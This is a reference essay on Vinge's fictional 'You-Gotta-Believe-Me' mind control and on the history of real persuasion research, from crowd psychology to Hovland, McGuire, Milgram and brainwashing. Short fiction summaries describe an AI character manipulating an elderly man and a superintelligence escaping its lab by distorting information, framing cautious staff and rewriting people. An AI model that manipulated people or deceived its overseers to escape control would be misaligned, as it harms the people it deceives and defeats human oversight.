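# Irresistible persuasion and AI: Vinge's "You-Gotta-Believe-Me" idea, its history and the evidence

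## What "You-Gotta-Believe-Me" means in Vinge's novel, and how persuasion is measured

You-Gotta-Believe-Me, or YGBM, is a fictional technology that makes people believe or want whatever its user chooses. The name comes from the first chapter of Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *Rainbows End* (2006). Vinge describes YGBM as mind control and writes that "weak, social forms of YGBM drove all human history." In the novel, the strong form, which he also calls irresistible persuasion, has been a subject of academic study for more than a hundred years and a credible technological goal for thirty. Some version of it has worked under controlled laboratory conditions for the last ten years.

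Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for almost thirty years. Outside science fiction, he is best known for the "Singularity", his term for a burst of technological change so rapid that humanity would be unrecognisable afterwards. *Rainbows End* is set in the years before such a burst. In his review *Vinge's Singular Vision* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), Stewart Brand called the project at the centre of the plot "subtle, targeted mind control".

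Real research on persuasion also has a long history, from the crowd psychology of the 1890s to experiments in 2026 in which AI systems out-persuaded human experts. To compare this history with the one in Vinge's novel, we need to know when the novel is set. Vinge told the magazine Locus in 2008 that the story takes place around 2025, and he gave the same year in *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (Farrell, 2006). If it is set in 2025, then in the novel's history academic study began before 1925, irresistible persuasion became a credible technological goal in about 1995, and laboratories got some version of it to work in about 2015. Since Vinge said "around", each date could be off by a few years.

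In 2006, readers could already check the dates for academic study and the technological goal against the real past, but the laboratory date was still nine years away. That date shouldn't be read as a considered forecast. The trends Vinge listed for Farrell as the basis of the book were mobile phones, wireless networks and computers embedded in ordinary objects. The history of YGBM takes up three sentences of a thriller and is there to make a frightening idea sound overdue.

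### The honeyed-nougat test

The plot starts on September 20 at a football match between Greece and Pakistan in Lahore, where the stadium displays show a thirty-second advertisement for honeyed nougats at half-time. Three minutes later nougat sales jump, and the advertisement earns back its cost a hundred times over. Amateur marketing analysts examine it, find nothing subliminal, and decide the jump was a coincidence, since one-in-a-million events are common among trillions of events.

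Günberk Braun, an officer of the EU Intelligence Board, turns the puzzle into a training drill for Europe's disease-defence centre. The centre's analysts show the half-time advertisements to small groups of people. The nougat advertisement has no effect, but a dating-service advertisement occasionally makes a viewer want nougats. It had aired only briefly and has a distracting pattern of intersecting lines in the background. The analysts then show it to people with different infection histories. Antibodies to a mild respiratory virus that surfaced on July 23 make no difference. However, people who caught a related strain, which the centre had reported on July 18, crave nougats when they see the pattern.

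The weapon in Vinge's novel has two parts. A virus with almost no symptoms spreads through a population and prepares the people it infects. Later a signal, such as an image in a broadcast or an email, sets off the response. The nougat advertisement gave everyone an innocent explanation for the surge.

Braun first takes this for a new kind of germ warfare, since the same pairing could blind or kill people on command. But his analysts conclude that the craving must have been part of what the enemy was testing. Any visible symptom would have been enough to test remote triggering, and a sudden craving for one brand of sweet is much more specific than that.

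The weapon still lacks "higher semantic control". Vinge does not define the phrase, but the context makes its meaning fairly clear. A craving for nougats is a very simple desire. To make someone trust a particular leader, or believe that a war is just, the weapon would have to produce a state of mind that has much more content and fits with everything else the person knows. The weapon's builder expects to achieve this in about another year. He could then control the people immediately around him, and almost everyone else by spreading an infection across whole populations and using a few broadcasts that everyone watches.

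### Vaz's case for benevolent control

The builder is Alfred Vaz, who runs a secretive department of India's External Intelligence Agency. Braun brings the discovery to Vaz, who is now in charge of investigating the project he slipped into the San Diego laboratories three years earlier. Vaz recruits an anonymous online operator known as Rabbit to do the legwork, and plans to give Rabbit false leads.

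Vaz has better reasons than most villains. As he sees it, only a couple of nations could destroy the world in the twentieth century, and humanity survived mostly by luck. Dozens of countries later came within reach of that power, but by then governments had learned some sense. Then weapons of mass killing became cheap enough for regional and racial hate groups, and Vaz and others responded by addressing the real grievances behind those groups. By the time of the story, cults and small criminal gangs can afford such weapons, and a dozen lines of research could make them available to anyone having a bad day.

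Vaz believes a government that stopped the research would lose what it was trying to protect, because modern states owe their wealth to hundreds of millions of educated people who are free to create things, and the weapons are a by-product of the same creativity. If nobody can halt the inventions or rely on every person to leave them alone, the remaining option is to change what people want, which Vaz thinks of as putting the world "under adult supervision".

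Vinge took the diagnosis seriously. He asked Farrell to picture a graph showing the price of a terrible device and the number of people who could get it, and wondered how many days civilisation would have left once the price fell to thirty or forty dollars. He said that Vaz was "probably" right about how close the world of the story had come to that point. He was calmer about the real world of 2006, and judged even nuclear terrorism less frightening than the Soviet-American stand-off had been.

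Braun believes that effective YGBM would be the end of history, because it would end all striving for good against evil. If one man decided what everyone wants, no one else could want to correct him when he was wrong. Vaz replies that the technology would be in the right hands, but his only support for this is his confidence in himself. During the novel he lies to his closest colleagues and uses gas on an old man and his granddaughter.

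Vaz's argument has a further problem, which no one raises in the Barcelona meeting. It rests on dangerous technology getting cheaper, but YGBM is itself dangerous, and a virus plus a picture does not sound expensive. By his own reasoning, the cults would soon have it too, unless he used it to stop everyone else from developing it, permanently and without a single lapse. The plot partly supports this. An American military strike on the laboratories wrecks his project. Afterwards, an officer of the US Department of Homeland Security discusses a related attack, in which someone struck through the network at a biologically prepared victim, and says the technique is too interesting to ignore.

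### Earlier stories of rewritten minds

Vinge had used a version of the idea earlier, in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where researchers follow an ancient recipe from a lost archive and build a malign superintelligence. A character named Ravna guesses that it escaped their control by distorting the information on the laboratory's network, so that the most careful staff looked incompetent and invented emergencies seemed to call for stronger machines with fewer safeguards. She supposes that it may have ended by killing the humans or "rewriting" them. A trader who had visited the colony noticed that certain officials had changed and behaved as if they were somebody's fingers.

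Ravna's guess covers two different processes. One is deception, such as framing a cautious colleague, which leaves the people it fools thinking for themselves but with bad information. The other is rewriting a person, after which that person no longer thinks for themselves.

Charles Stross's *Antibodies* (2000) depicts only the rewriting of brains. A mathematician finds a fast method for solving a large class of problems that everyone had thought intractable. Newborn AIs use it to take over the world's computers, then learn to infect brains. Two policemen controlled by one of these AIs sit the narrator in front of a bank of screens showing a writhing pattern, accompanied by waves of noise. He compares the attack to a buffer overflow, a hacking technique in which an oversized input spills into memory the attacker shouldn't be able to reach. The narrator survives because an implant monitors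 the speech area of his brain for intruders. During the attack, he feels an overwhelming urge to laugh.

Stross's screen works on anyone who looks at it, whereas Vaz's pattern works only on people already infected with a virus. Neither contains an argument. Since 2018, researchers have run real experiments on far milder stimuli, optimised to steer perception and choice.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and mind control

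Vinge uses "irresistible persuasion" and "mind control" interchangeably, and he describes ordinary social influence as a weak form of the same thing. That puts a good speech and a brain-altering virus on the same scale. This is fine for a novel, but anyone judging real evidence has to distinguish several things that he groups together.

*Persuasion* means changing what people believe, want or do through communication. The term is broad and covers both honest argument and less honest methods. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. *Coercion* uses force or threats to make the alternatives worse, so it can change what people do without changing what they believe. *Mind control* here means producing a belief or desire directly, without the person's own judgment affecting the result.

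A seller who describes the taste and price of her nougats is persuading. If she falsely says that only three boxes are left, she is manipulating. An employer who threatens to fire anyone who doesn't buy a box is coercing his staff, who may buy the nougats but still hate them. Vaz's moiré pattern is an example of mind control.

The borders are not sharp, and most advertising sits somewhere between plain information and a trick. One useful check is whether the influence still works once the target understands it. The customer who learns that the shop has a full storeroom loses her reason to hurry. The threat worked on the employee because he knew about it. A football fan who learns about the virus presumably still wants the nougat.

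*Rainbows End* also contains plenty of ordinary manipulation. Rabbit spends much of the story as a voice in the ear of Robert Gu, an elderly poet recovering from Alzheimer's disease, who later says that no one had ever been able to manipulate him so well. Rabbit may or may not be an AI; Vinge told Farrell that the text contains no sure answer. Either way, Rabbit manipulates Gu by talking to him. This is closer to present-day technology than Vaz's weapon is, and it suggests what a conversational machine might do to someone desperate. It also raises a doubt about Vinge's single scale, because better talking may never become mind control, and the two could need different mechanisms.

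### Five criteria for irresistible persuasion

Vinge gives no test for when persuasion counts as irresistible. The following five criteria are this reference's yardstick, not his:

1. **Reach.** It works on nearly everyone, including people who start out hostile or well informed.
2. **Free choice of belief.** The persuader can pick any belief, including false ones and ones that cut against the target's interests.
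3. **Durability.** The change is still there weeks or months later, after the target has slept on it, read the news and talked to friends.
4. **Action.** People act on the new belief when acting costs them something.
5. **No cooperation.** It works on people who have not agreed to listen and would prefer not to.

Vaz's test at the football match meets two of these. The fans bought nougats, though that is a small action, and their only cooperation was looking at a stadium display. The test fails on reach, because only people with the right infection responded, and on free choice of belief, because it produced one craving and no beliefs. Vinge does not say whether the craving lasted. In the rest of Vaz's programme, a wider infection would extend the reach, and higher semantic control would let him choose the belief.

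Persuasion can be dangerous well short of this very high standard. An influence that moved one voter in fifty would not have the reach the standard requires, but it could still decide a close election. *Superhuman persuasion*, which means persuading better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions, is also a much lower standard. If the best humans moved their listeners by five points on some scale and a machine moved them by eight, the machine would be superhuman, though most of its listeners might still disagree with it.

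### How an experiment measures persuasion

Those points need explaining. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that their city should replace its buses with trams. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) They recruit 1,000 people and ask each one how far they agree, from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement. A computer then splits them at random into two groups of 500. One group discusses trams with the chatbot. The other is the *control group*, which discusses something unrelated, such as cooking, for the same length of time. Afterwards everyone answers the tram question again. The effect is a subtraction:

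effect = average score of the persuaded group − average score of the control group

If the averages are 50 and 40, the effect is 10 percentage points.

Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference to the chatbot. If people had chosen their own conversation, more of those who already liked trams would have picked the one about trams. A random split makes the groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody measured. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If a bus strike that week made everyone 2 points more favorable to trams, the averages would become 52 and 42, and the effect would still be 10 points.

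Chance can also produce an apparent effect. With a standard deviation of 25 points and 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the effect is about 3 points either way, so a 2-point result could easily be chance, while a 10-point result is unlikely to be. False positives become more likely as researchers test more things. Braun's analysts list half a million possible tests of the nougat affair. If they ran them all and accepted every result that had a one-in-twenty probability of arising by chance, they would get about 25,000 false positives, which is why Vinge has them exercise "statistical restraint". Their key comparison is also weak because nobody assigned the July 18 virus at random, so the people who caught it may have differed from the others in where they lived or what they liked to eat.

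This much is routine. The harder part is knowing what an average means. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that everyone in the tram experiment starts at 40 and that the control group stays there. At least three quite different things could lie behind a 10-point effect:

| What the 500 persuaded people do | Their average afterwards | How many end above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them rise by 10 points | 50 | 0 |
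| 100 rise by 50 points and 400 do not move | 50 | 100 |
| 300 rise by 20 points and 200 fall by 5 | 50 | 300 |

The average shift is 10 points in all three rows. In the top row, the chatbot moved everyone a little but won nobody over. In the middle row, it failed to persuade four people in five and turned the remaining fifth into keen supporters. In the bottom row, it won over a majority and annoyed the rest. These differences matter when judging whether persuasion is irresistible, because a few very suggestible people can produce a sizeable average while everybody else is immune.

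Researchers can partly solve this problem by publishing the full spread of scores, which in the middle row would form two separate clumps. They cannot solve it completely, because each person has two possible scores, the one they would give after the tram conversation and the one they would give without it, and no experiment can observe both. Comparing each person's answers before and after the conversation helps, but people's answers also shift by a few points for no reason when they are asked the same question twice.

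An irresistible chatbot would move nearly everyone who talked to it close to 100, whatever their starting score. With the control group at 40, the largest possible effect is 100 − 40 = 60 points, so the 10-point chatbot has achieved a sixth of it. An irresistible chatbot would also have to succeed when the researchers told it to argue for buses.

To measure durability, the researchers survey both groups again after, say, a month. If the averages are then 44 and 40, the effect has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so 40 per cent of it remains. Some people never answer the second survey. If the people the chatbot irritated are the most likely to drop out, the remaining effect will look bigger than it is.

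Researchers need a different measure to find out whether persuasion changes what people do. Participants give up nothing by choosing a number on a scale, and some guess which answer the researchers want and give it. A stronger test would be to give everyone a few dollars, let them donate the money to the tram campaign, and compare donations between the groups.

The criterion of no cooperation is the hardest to test in such experiments, because everyone in them has volunteered, usually for pay, and has agreed to sit through the conversation. Outside an experiment, people can close the chat window, change the subject or ask a friend. A chatbot that moves paid volunteers by 10 points may move the general public by much less, because most people would never have stayed to listen.

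## From crowd suggestion to limited effects: persuasion research, 1890s to 1980s

The scholars who founded the study of mass influence had no control groups, and they thought this influence was close to automatic. In *The Crowd* (1895), Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on psychology, wrote that a person in a crowd acts on a suggestion with "irresistible impetuosity". In Vinge's fictional history, academic study of irresistible persuasion began some time before 1925, so the novel matches the real past quite well on this point.

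Le Bon modelled his account of crowds on hypnosis, which French doctors were then using on psychiatric patients. He thought that being in a crowd made a person feel powerful and, because he was anonymous, no longer responsible. Feelings then spread from person to person like an infection. Most important, the person became as suggestible as a hypnotised patient, until he was "an automaton who has ceased to be guided by his will". Le Bon believed that a great national event could turn a whole country into a crowd, even if its people were not gathered in one place.

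Le Bon's evidence was mostly historical anecdote. One example was the night of 4 August 1789, when French nobles voted to give up their feudal privileges. He was certain that none of them would have done so alone. He may have been right, but peasants had spent the previous weeks burning manor houses, and a noble who heard that news at home might also have decided that his privileges were not worth keeping. Le Bon had no way to separate the effect of the crowd from the effect of the news.

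Gabriel Tarde, a French sociologist of the same period, thought imitation was the basic process of social life. He distinguished crowds from *publics*, whose members live far apart but read the same newspapers. He thought newspapers gave people something to talk about, and that opinion then formed in conversation. American researchers reached a similar view when they studied voters in 1940.

### Suggestion theory

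American psychologists soon lost interest in the crowd mind but kept the idea of suggestion. Parsons (2024) collected more than thirty texts from this period in *Early Media Effects Theory & the Suggestion Doctrine*, and points out that social psychologists of the early 1900s would have called suggestion what media scholars now call persuasion. By the usual definition, from William McDougall's 1908 textbook, suggestion leads a person to accept a proposition with conviction but without logically adequate grounds, which is closer to manipulation than to argument. Walter Dill Scott, the leading advertising psychologist of the time, told businesses that suggestion worked on every normal person and that people seldom reasoned at all.

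Psychologists ran many experiments on suggestion, but the results often had another explanation. In 1936 Irving Lorge found that people agreed more with the remark that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing when they thought Thomas Jefferson had written it than when they thought Lenin had. Lorge took this as evidence that a prestigious name sways people without any thought on their part. Solomon Asch disagreed. In 1948 he reported that students asked to explain the remark took "rebellion" to mean political agitation if it was attributed to Jefferson, but violent revolution if it was attributed to Lenin, so they were judging two different statements, and judging each fairly sensibly.

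Asch's objection applies to a lot of persuasion research, including recent work. An experiment can show that a message changed people's answers without showing that it bypassed their judgment.

### Lasswell and the "magic bullet"

The First World War became suggestion theory's biggest subject. In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described propaganda as managing opinions and attitudes through "social suggestion". He sorted propaganda by target. Governments wanted their own citizens to hate the enemy, their allies to stay friendly, neutral countries to help, and enemy soldiers and civilians to lose heart.

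Lasswell worked from documents such as leaflets, newspapers and memoirs, from which he could learn a great deal about what the propagandists sent out but much less about how it affected readers. A German soldier who surrendered in 1918 with an Allied leaflet may have found it convincing, but his side was losing and he was probably hungry, which could also explain why he surrendered.

Later textbooks often credit Lasswell with the *magic bullet* model, also called the hypodermic needle model, in which a media message directly affects a passive audience and everyone reacts in much the same way. The textbooks usually add that scholars believed this until proper research refuted it in the 1940s.

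Later scholars questioned whether anyone had held the model. Neither name for it appears in Lasswell's book, and both came into use only after the Second World War. Steven Chaffee and John Hochheimer argued in 1985 that postwar researchers had built a straw man to make their own findings look more impressive, and Michael Sproule called the model a myth in 1989. Their critics can point to Le Bon's automaton and to definitions like McDougall's, which do describe people accepting ideas without thinking.

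Many early scholars did believe in near-automatic influence, but the sceptics are right that they did not believe it worked on everybody. Le Bon thought that suggestibility varied, although his list of the most suggestible people (women, children and "savages") owed more to prejudice than to research. His American successors tested whether suggestibility depended on age, schooling, mood or the standing of the speaker. Leonard Doob, who wrote a major book on the psychology of propaganda in 1935, warned that individual differences would always leave a "sphere of unpredictability".

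The most famous supposed case of a magic bullet is the radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which Orson Welles broadcast in October 1938 in the style of a news bulletin. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, estimated that about six million people heard it and that over a million of them were frightened. Even by that estimate, only about one listener in five was frightened, and the estimate relied on a survey taken weeks later, after newspapers had printed stories of mass panic. Cantril found that better-educated listeners were less likely to be fooled. Some had checked whether other stations were also reporting a Martian invasion.

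### The US Army tests its films

During the Second World War the US Army showed recruits *Why We Fight*, a series of films by the Hollywood director Frank Capra, to explain the war and make them more willing to fight. The Army asked a team under Carl Hovland, a psychologist from Yale, to find out whether the films worked. Unlike Le Bon and Lasswell, Hovland could show a film to some companies of soldiers and not others, then give both groups the same questionnaire.

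Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949), in *Experiments on Mass Communication*, used the film *The Battle of Britain* as their main example. Asked why the Germans had failed to destroy British aircraft on the ground, 78 per cent of the men who had seen the film knew that the British had kept their planes scattered around the edges of the airfields, against 21 per cent of the control group. Opinions moved less. The share who thought the bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England rose from 43 to 58 per cent. On the question the Army cared about most, whether the men would rather serve in the United States or in a fighting unit overseas, 41 per cent of those who had seen the film chose overseas, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not.

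According to a summary that the Social Science Research Council printed in June 1949, every orientation film the team studied showed the same pattern: large gains in knowledge, smaller changes of opinion, and little or no effect on motivation. Hovland's team considered several explanations, including that the men had already heard much of the case for war from newspapers and radio, that one film of under an hour may be too little, and that no film could remove a man's wish to stay alive. The Army had a captive audience, a large budget and a cause that most of the men already supported, but its films still did not make them noticeably keener to fight.

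The team questioned some men five days after the film and others after nine weeks. The second group remembered fewer facts, but on some questions of opinion the film's effect was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and his colleagues called this a *sleeper effect*. They suspected that some men had distrusted the film at first because it came from the Army, and had later remembered the message but forgotten where they heard it.

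Another of their experiments compared one-sided and two-sided arguments. In early 1945 the Army worried that soldiers expected Japan to collapse as soon as Germany did. The team recorded two radio talks, both arguing that the Pacific war would last at least two more years after a German surrender. One gave only the arguments for this view, while the other also mentioned the main arguments against it. Among men who initially expected a short war, the one-sided talk produced a net shift of 36 per cent and the two-sided talk 48 per cent. (A net shift is the share of people who moved towards the message minus the share who moved away.) Better-educated men also responded more to the two-sided talk. For less-educated men who already agreed, the one-sided talk worked much better, and the two-sided talk may have pushed a few of them away from the message.

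No single message was best for every soldier, because the same words persuaded some and made others harder to persuade. The experiment also shows that a sincere persuader can spread a false belief, since Japan surrendered only about three months after Germany.

### Source credibility and the sleeper effect

After the war Hovland returned to Yale and set up a research programme whose members varied the speaker, the message or the audience and measured the effect on opinions. In the best-known study, from 1951, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four topics, such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible at the time. Every student read the same text on each topic, but the named source differed. For the submarine article, half the students saw the name of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the development of the atomic bomb, and the other half saw *Pravda*,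 the Soviet party newspaper.

Across all four topics, the net shift of opinion towards the article was about 23 per cent with a trusted source and 7 per cent with a distrusted one. On submarines, the shift was 36 per cent when the article carried Oppenheimer's name and zero when it carried *Pravda*'s. Both groups learned the facts in the articles equally well, so the distrustful readers had taken in the argument but were less often persuaded by it.

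Hovland and Weiss asked again four weeks later. By then the trusted sources had lost about half of their effect, the distrusted ones had gained, and the two groups were roughly level. Herbert Kelman, then Hovland's student, designed an experiment to find out why. (Roger Shepard's 1998 memoir *Carl Iver Hovland* includes Kelman's account of how the resulting 1953 paper began.) High-school students heard a talk in favour of lenient treatment for young offenders. Some believed that the speaker was a judge, and others believed he had a criminal past. Three weeks later the speaker's identity no longer made a difference, but the gap came back when Kelman reminded the students who the speaker was. They still remembered him but had stopped connecting him with what he said.

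In the 1970s Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald tried repeatedly to produce the sleeper effect, a real increase in persuasion over time, and failed. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues did produce it in 1988, but mainly when people read the message before learning that its source was unreliable. If that is right, a warning works better before a false claim than after it, and a survey taken the same day may underestimate how much a disreputable source will eventually persuade people.

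### Erie County and limited effects

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wanted to know what happens when people choose what to read, rather than being handed it by an experimenter in a laboratory. They followed the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie in Erie County, Ohio. Their interviewers visited a panel of 600 residents every month from May to November. Because repeated interviews might change how people thought, the team also questioned separate groups of similar residents less often, as a check.

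Their book, *The People's Choice* (1944), compares the panel's voting intentions in May and October. Between those months, 53 per cent stuck with the same party. Another 14 per cent began undecided and settled on the party that their religion, income and place of residence would have predicted. Only 8 per cent switched from one party to the other.

The people who followed the campaign most closely had mostly made up their minds already, and they paid more attention to their own side. The few who were open to persuasion were the hardest to reach, because they had little interest in politics. Undecided people often named a friend or relative as an influence. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed that ideas pass from the media to well-informed "opinion leaders", who then pass them on in conversation. They called this the *two-step flow*, which resembles Tarde's earlier account of how opinion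 spreads.

The study proves less than its reputation suggests. Nobody in Erie County escaped the campaign, so there was no control group. *The People's Choice* described the 53 per cent as people whom the campaign had "reinforced", but some of them would surely have voted the same way if both candidates had stayed silent. The two campaigns were also pushing voters in opposite directions, so even strong effects could have largely cancelled out. Researchers could not measure one side's effect properly until much later, when they ran field experiments that sent campaign messages to some voters and not to others.

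Still, the Erie County findings agreed with the Army's, and by 1960 Joseph Klapper had enough similar studies to summarize in *The Effects of Mass Communication*. He concluded that the media are seldom the sole cause of a change in their audience. They work through other influences, such as what people already believe, which messages they choose to hear and remember, and what their friends think. These influences usually protect existing opinions, so the most common effect of mass communication is to strengthen the views people already have. This became known as the *limited effects* view.

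Klapper thought the media could convert people when the protective influences were absent or were themselves pushing towards change. He also thought the media were quite good at forming opinions on new subjects, where people had nothing to defend. In 1948, Lazarsfeld and the sociologist Robert Merton had listed monopoly, where nobody is able to answer back, among the conditions under which propaganda works best. The limits in "limited effects" therefore depend partly on the society, and they would be weaker for someone who controlled all the news or who got to people before they had formed an opinion.

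### McGuire's inoculation experiments

William McGuire reversed the usual question and asked how to make people harder to persuade. He was prompted partly by the Korean War, after which a few American prisoners chose to stay with their captors and many people at home blamed brainwashing. Another reason was a 1953 experiment in which Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis argued to students that the Soviet Union would not soon be able to build atomic bombs in large numbers. At first, a one-sided argument and a two-sided argument worked about equally well, with net shifts of 64 and 69 per cent. A week later, some of the students heard the opposite case. Among them, the effect of the one-sided argument fell to 2 per cent, while that of the two-sided argument held at 61 per cent.

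McGuire thought this resembled vaccination. A body that has never been exposed to a germ has no defences against it, and a small dose of the weakened germ prompts the body to build some. He reasoned that a belief nobody has ever challenged should be similarly vulnerable. To test this, he needed beliefs that his students had never heard anyone question. He chose medical commonplaces, which he called *cultural truisms*, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal or that mental illness is not contagious.

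In the experiment he and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961, students first received one of two defences of a truism. The *supportive* defence gave them more reasons to believe it. The *refutational* defence mentioned some arguments against it and then showed what was wrong with them. Two days later the students read an essay attacking the truism, then rated their belief in it from 1 to 15. For comparison, the researchers also measured belief in truisms attacked without any defence and in truisms left alone.

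| What the students had read about a truism | Average belief (1 to 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| An attack only | 6.6 |
| A supportive defence, then an attack | 7.4 |
| A refutational defence, then an attack | 10.3 |

Without a defence, the attack lowered belief by 6 points. After a supportive defence, it still lowered belief by 5.2 points, so extra reasons for brushing one's teeth barely helped. After a refutational defence, it lowered belief by 2.3 points, about 60 per cent less than with no defence.

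McGuire argued that seeing a counterargument shows a person that her belief can be attacked, which motivates her to defend it. He thought that seeing the counterargument refuted also gives her material and some practice. In another experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire attacked the truisms with arguments that the defence had not covered. The protection was almost as strong, so the students could not have been merely repeating memorised answers. Researchers have since used inoculation against political advertising and misinformation, but the effects are weaker and tend to fade within weeks.

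The second row of the table shows that the undefended students' scores fell from about 83 to about 40, on a scale from 0 to 100, after they read one short essay. That is a very large effect, especially for an essay arguing for something false or at least silly. It worked because the students were almost certain of the truism and had never had to think about why. Confidence alone is therefore a poor guide to how well someone will resist persuasion. Most politically important beliefs are different, because people have usually heard the other side many times.

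### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s the Yale approach had produced inconsistent results. For example, an expert source made a message more persuasive in some experiments but not in others. The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that the effect depends on how hard the audience is thinking. They called their theory the *elaboration likelihood model* and set it out in full in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message and comparing them with what one already knows.

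When people are motivated and able to think, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the *central route*. They examine the arguments, so good ones persuade them and bad ones put them off. When people are bored, tired, distracted or unable to follow the arguments, they take the *peripheral route* and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is famous, likeable or an expert. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most thinking falls between them.

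An experiment with Rachel Goldman in 1981 shows how this works. The researchers played students a recorded proposal that their university should make everyone pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that the exam might start the next year, when they would have to take it, and others heard that it might start in ten years. Some heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones. The proposal came from either a commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

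Students who expected to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments and cared little who had made them. Those who would have left long before the exam responded mainly to the source, and the professor's commission impressed them even when its arguments were poor. This difference in how much the source mattered could explain why the Yale researchers got such mixed results.

The model also predicts that attitudes formed through the central route will last longer, hold up better against counterarguments and have more influence on what people do. Someone who has thought an argument through has connected its conclusion to many other things she knows, whereas merely liking the speaker leaves her with a single association that is easy to lose. Shelly Chaiken, who developed a similar theory, found some support for this in 1980. Students who expected to discuss the topic later thought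 harder about the message, and about ten days afterwards they had kept more of their new opinion.

If this is correct, irresistible persuasion faces a problem. Cues work without much thought, but the change they produce tends to fade. Lasting change requires the target to think about the argument, and a target who does so may notice that it is bad. A persuader could get around this by repeating the cues indefinitely, or by supplying false evidence that the target cannot check, since careful thought offers little protection when all the facts come from the persuader.

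A well-known weakness of the theory is that it does not explain what makes an argument strong. Petty and Cacioppo found their strong arguments by testing many and keeping those that gave people mostly favourable thoughts. That is a reasonable way to design an experiment, but it does not tell a persuader how to construct a strong argument. The theory can also explain a wide range of results after the fact. For example, it allows a speaker's expertise to act as a cue, as evidence, or as a reason to listen more closely.

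### Milgram's obedience experiments

The most dramatic influence psychologists produced in these decades involved hardly any message. In 1961 Stanley Milgram, also at Yale, recruited forty men for what he called a study of memory and punishment. Each man had to give another participant an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time through thirty switches from 15 to 450 volts. The other participant was an actor, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the actor pounded on the wall, and soon after that he stopped answering.

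If a man hesitated, the experimenter used a short list of stock phrases to tell him to go on. Yale students who read a description of the set-up guessed that about one man in a hundred would continue to the end. In fact, 26 of the 40 (65 per cent) did. By comparison, the Army's film had raised the share of men who wanted to fight overseas by three percentage points.

Milgram then changed the situation while keeping the instructions much the same. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, about one man in five went to 450 volts. One in ten did when two other supposed participants refused to continue, and none did when two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on. Obedience depended on an authority in the same room, the lack of anyone else objecting, and shocks that rose by only 15 volts at a time. The instructions changed too little to explain such large differences.

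Critics have since found from Milgram's records that the experimenter sometimes departed from his script and pressed people harder, and that some participants suspected the shocks were fake. These problems make the 65 per cent figure less certain, but they don't show that the message played a bigger role. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, most people were still willing to go on. Everyone who heard the most forceful phrase on the list, which told them they had no other choice, refused.

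Obedience also differs from belief. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued as they pressed the switches, and they gave little sign that they had come to believe the shocks were right. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some men told him they were raising the voltage but kept pressing the lowest switch.

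## Attempts to force belief: brainwashing, drugs and subliminal messages, 1950 to 1977

Milgram's volunteers obeyed without changing their minds. Some years before his experiments, during the Korean War, some American prisoners alarmed their government because they seemed to have both obeyed their captors and changed their minds. About three dozen captured airmen signed false confessions to taking part in germ warfare. After the 1953 armistice, 21 American soldiers and one British marine refused to go home.

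Communist police had produced strange confessions before. In the Moscow trials of the 1930s, veterans of the Russian Revolution admitted to plots that never existed. Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, confessed to treason in 1949, and William Oatis, an American reporter in Prague, confessed to spying in 1951. The journalist Edward Hunter gave the supposed technique its English name in 1950, when he translated a Chinese phrase as "brainwashing". Many people assumed Communist scientists had developed it from the work of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at a signal.

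In *Brainwashing*, a paper written at MIT in about 1960, Edgar Schein traced the popular fear of a "possibly irresistible weapon against the mind of man" to this assumption. In Vinge's novel, irresistible persuasion becomes a credible technological goal in about 1995, but real governments took the idea seriously more than forty years earlier.

### How interrogators obtained confessions

According to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, confessions like Mindszenty's led the CIA to commission a study from two doctors at Cornell, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff. The published version, *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956), drew on anonymous experts and on the two doctors' own examinations of recently released prisoners, both those who had cooperated with their captors and those who had not. Hinkle and Wolff found that the Soviet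 secret police had refined ordinary police methods, many of which the tsar's police had already used, and they found no new science.

In a typical case, the suspect was arrested and kept alone in a small cell. A light burned all night, and guards woke him if he turned over in his sleep. Nobody told him what he had supposedly done. After four to six weeks, most prisoners were exhausted, confused and desperate for company. The interrogator, whose job was to obtain a signed confession, was now the only person the prisoner could talk to. He might bully the prisoner for days and then offer him tea and sympathy. He also made the prisoner retell his life story again and again, rejecting each version. Eventually the two agreed on wording that, for example, turned a chat with a foreign diplomat into espionage, and by then some prisoners half believed the confession.

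Albert Biderman, a social scientist working for the US Air Force, interviewed airmen who had come home from Korea. His *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) describes the captors' methods as a way of teaching prisoners to comply. The captors isolated and exhausted the men, threatened them, granted occasional small favours, and enforced trivial rules until obeying became a habit. The airmen who had confessed retracted their confessions after their release.

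### Group pressure and "thought reform"

The Soviet police usually wanted a confession so that they could try the prisoner and then get rid of him, but the Chinese Communists, according to Schein, wanted to reform him. They put him in a cell with prisoners further along in their own reform instead of isolating him. Each man wrote a detailed autobiography, confessed to his "reactionary" thoughts, and criticised the others. A prisoner who was only pretending had to fool cellmates who were with him all day and competed to expose him.

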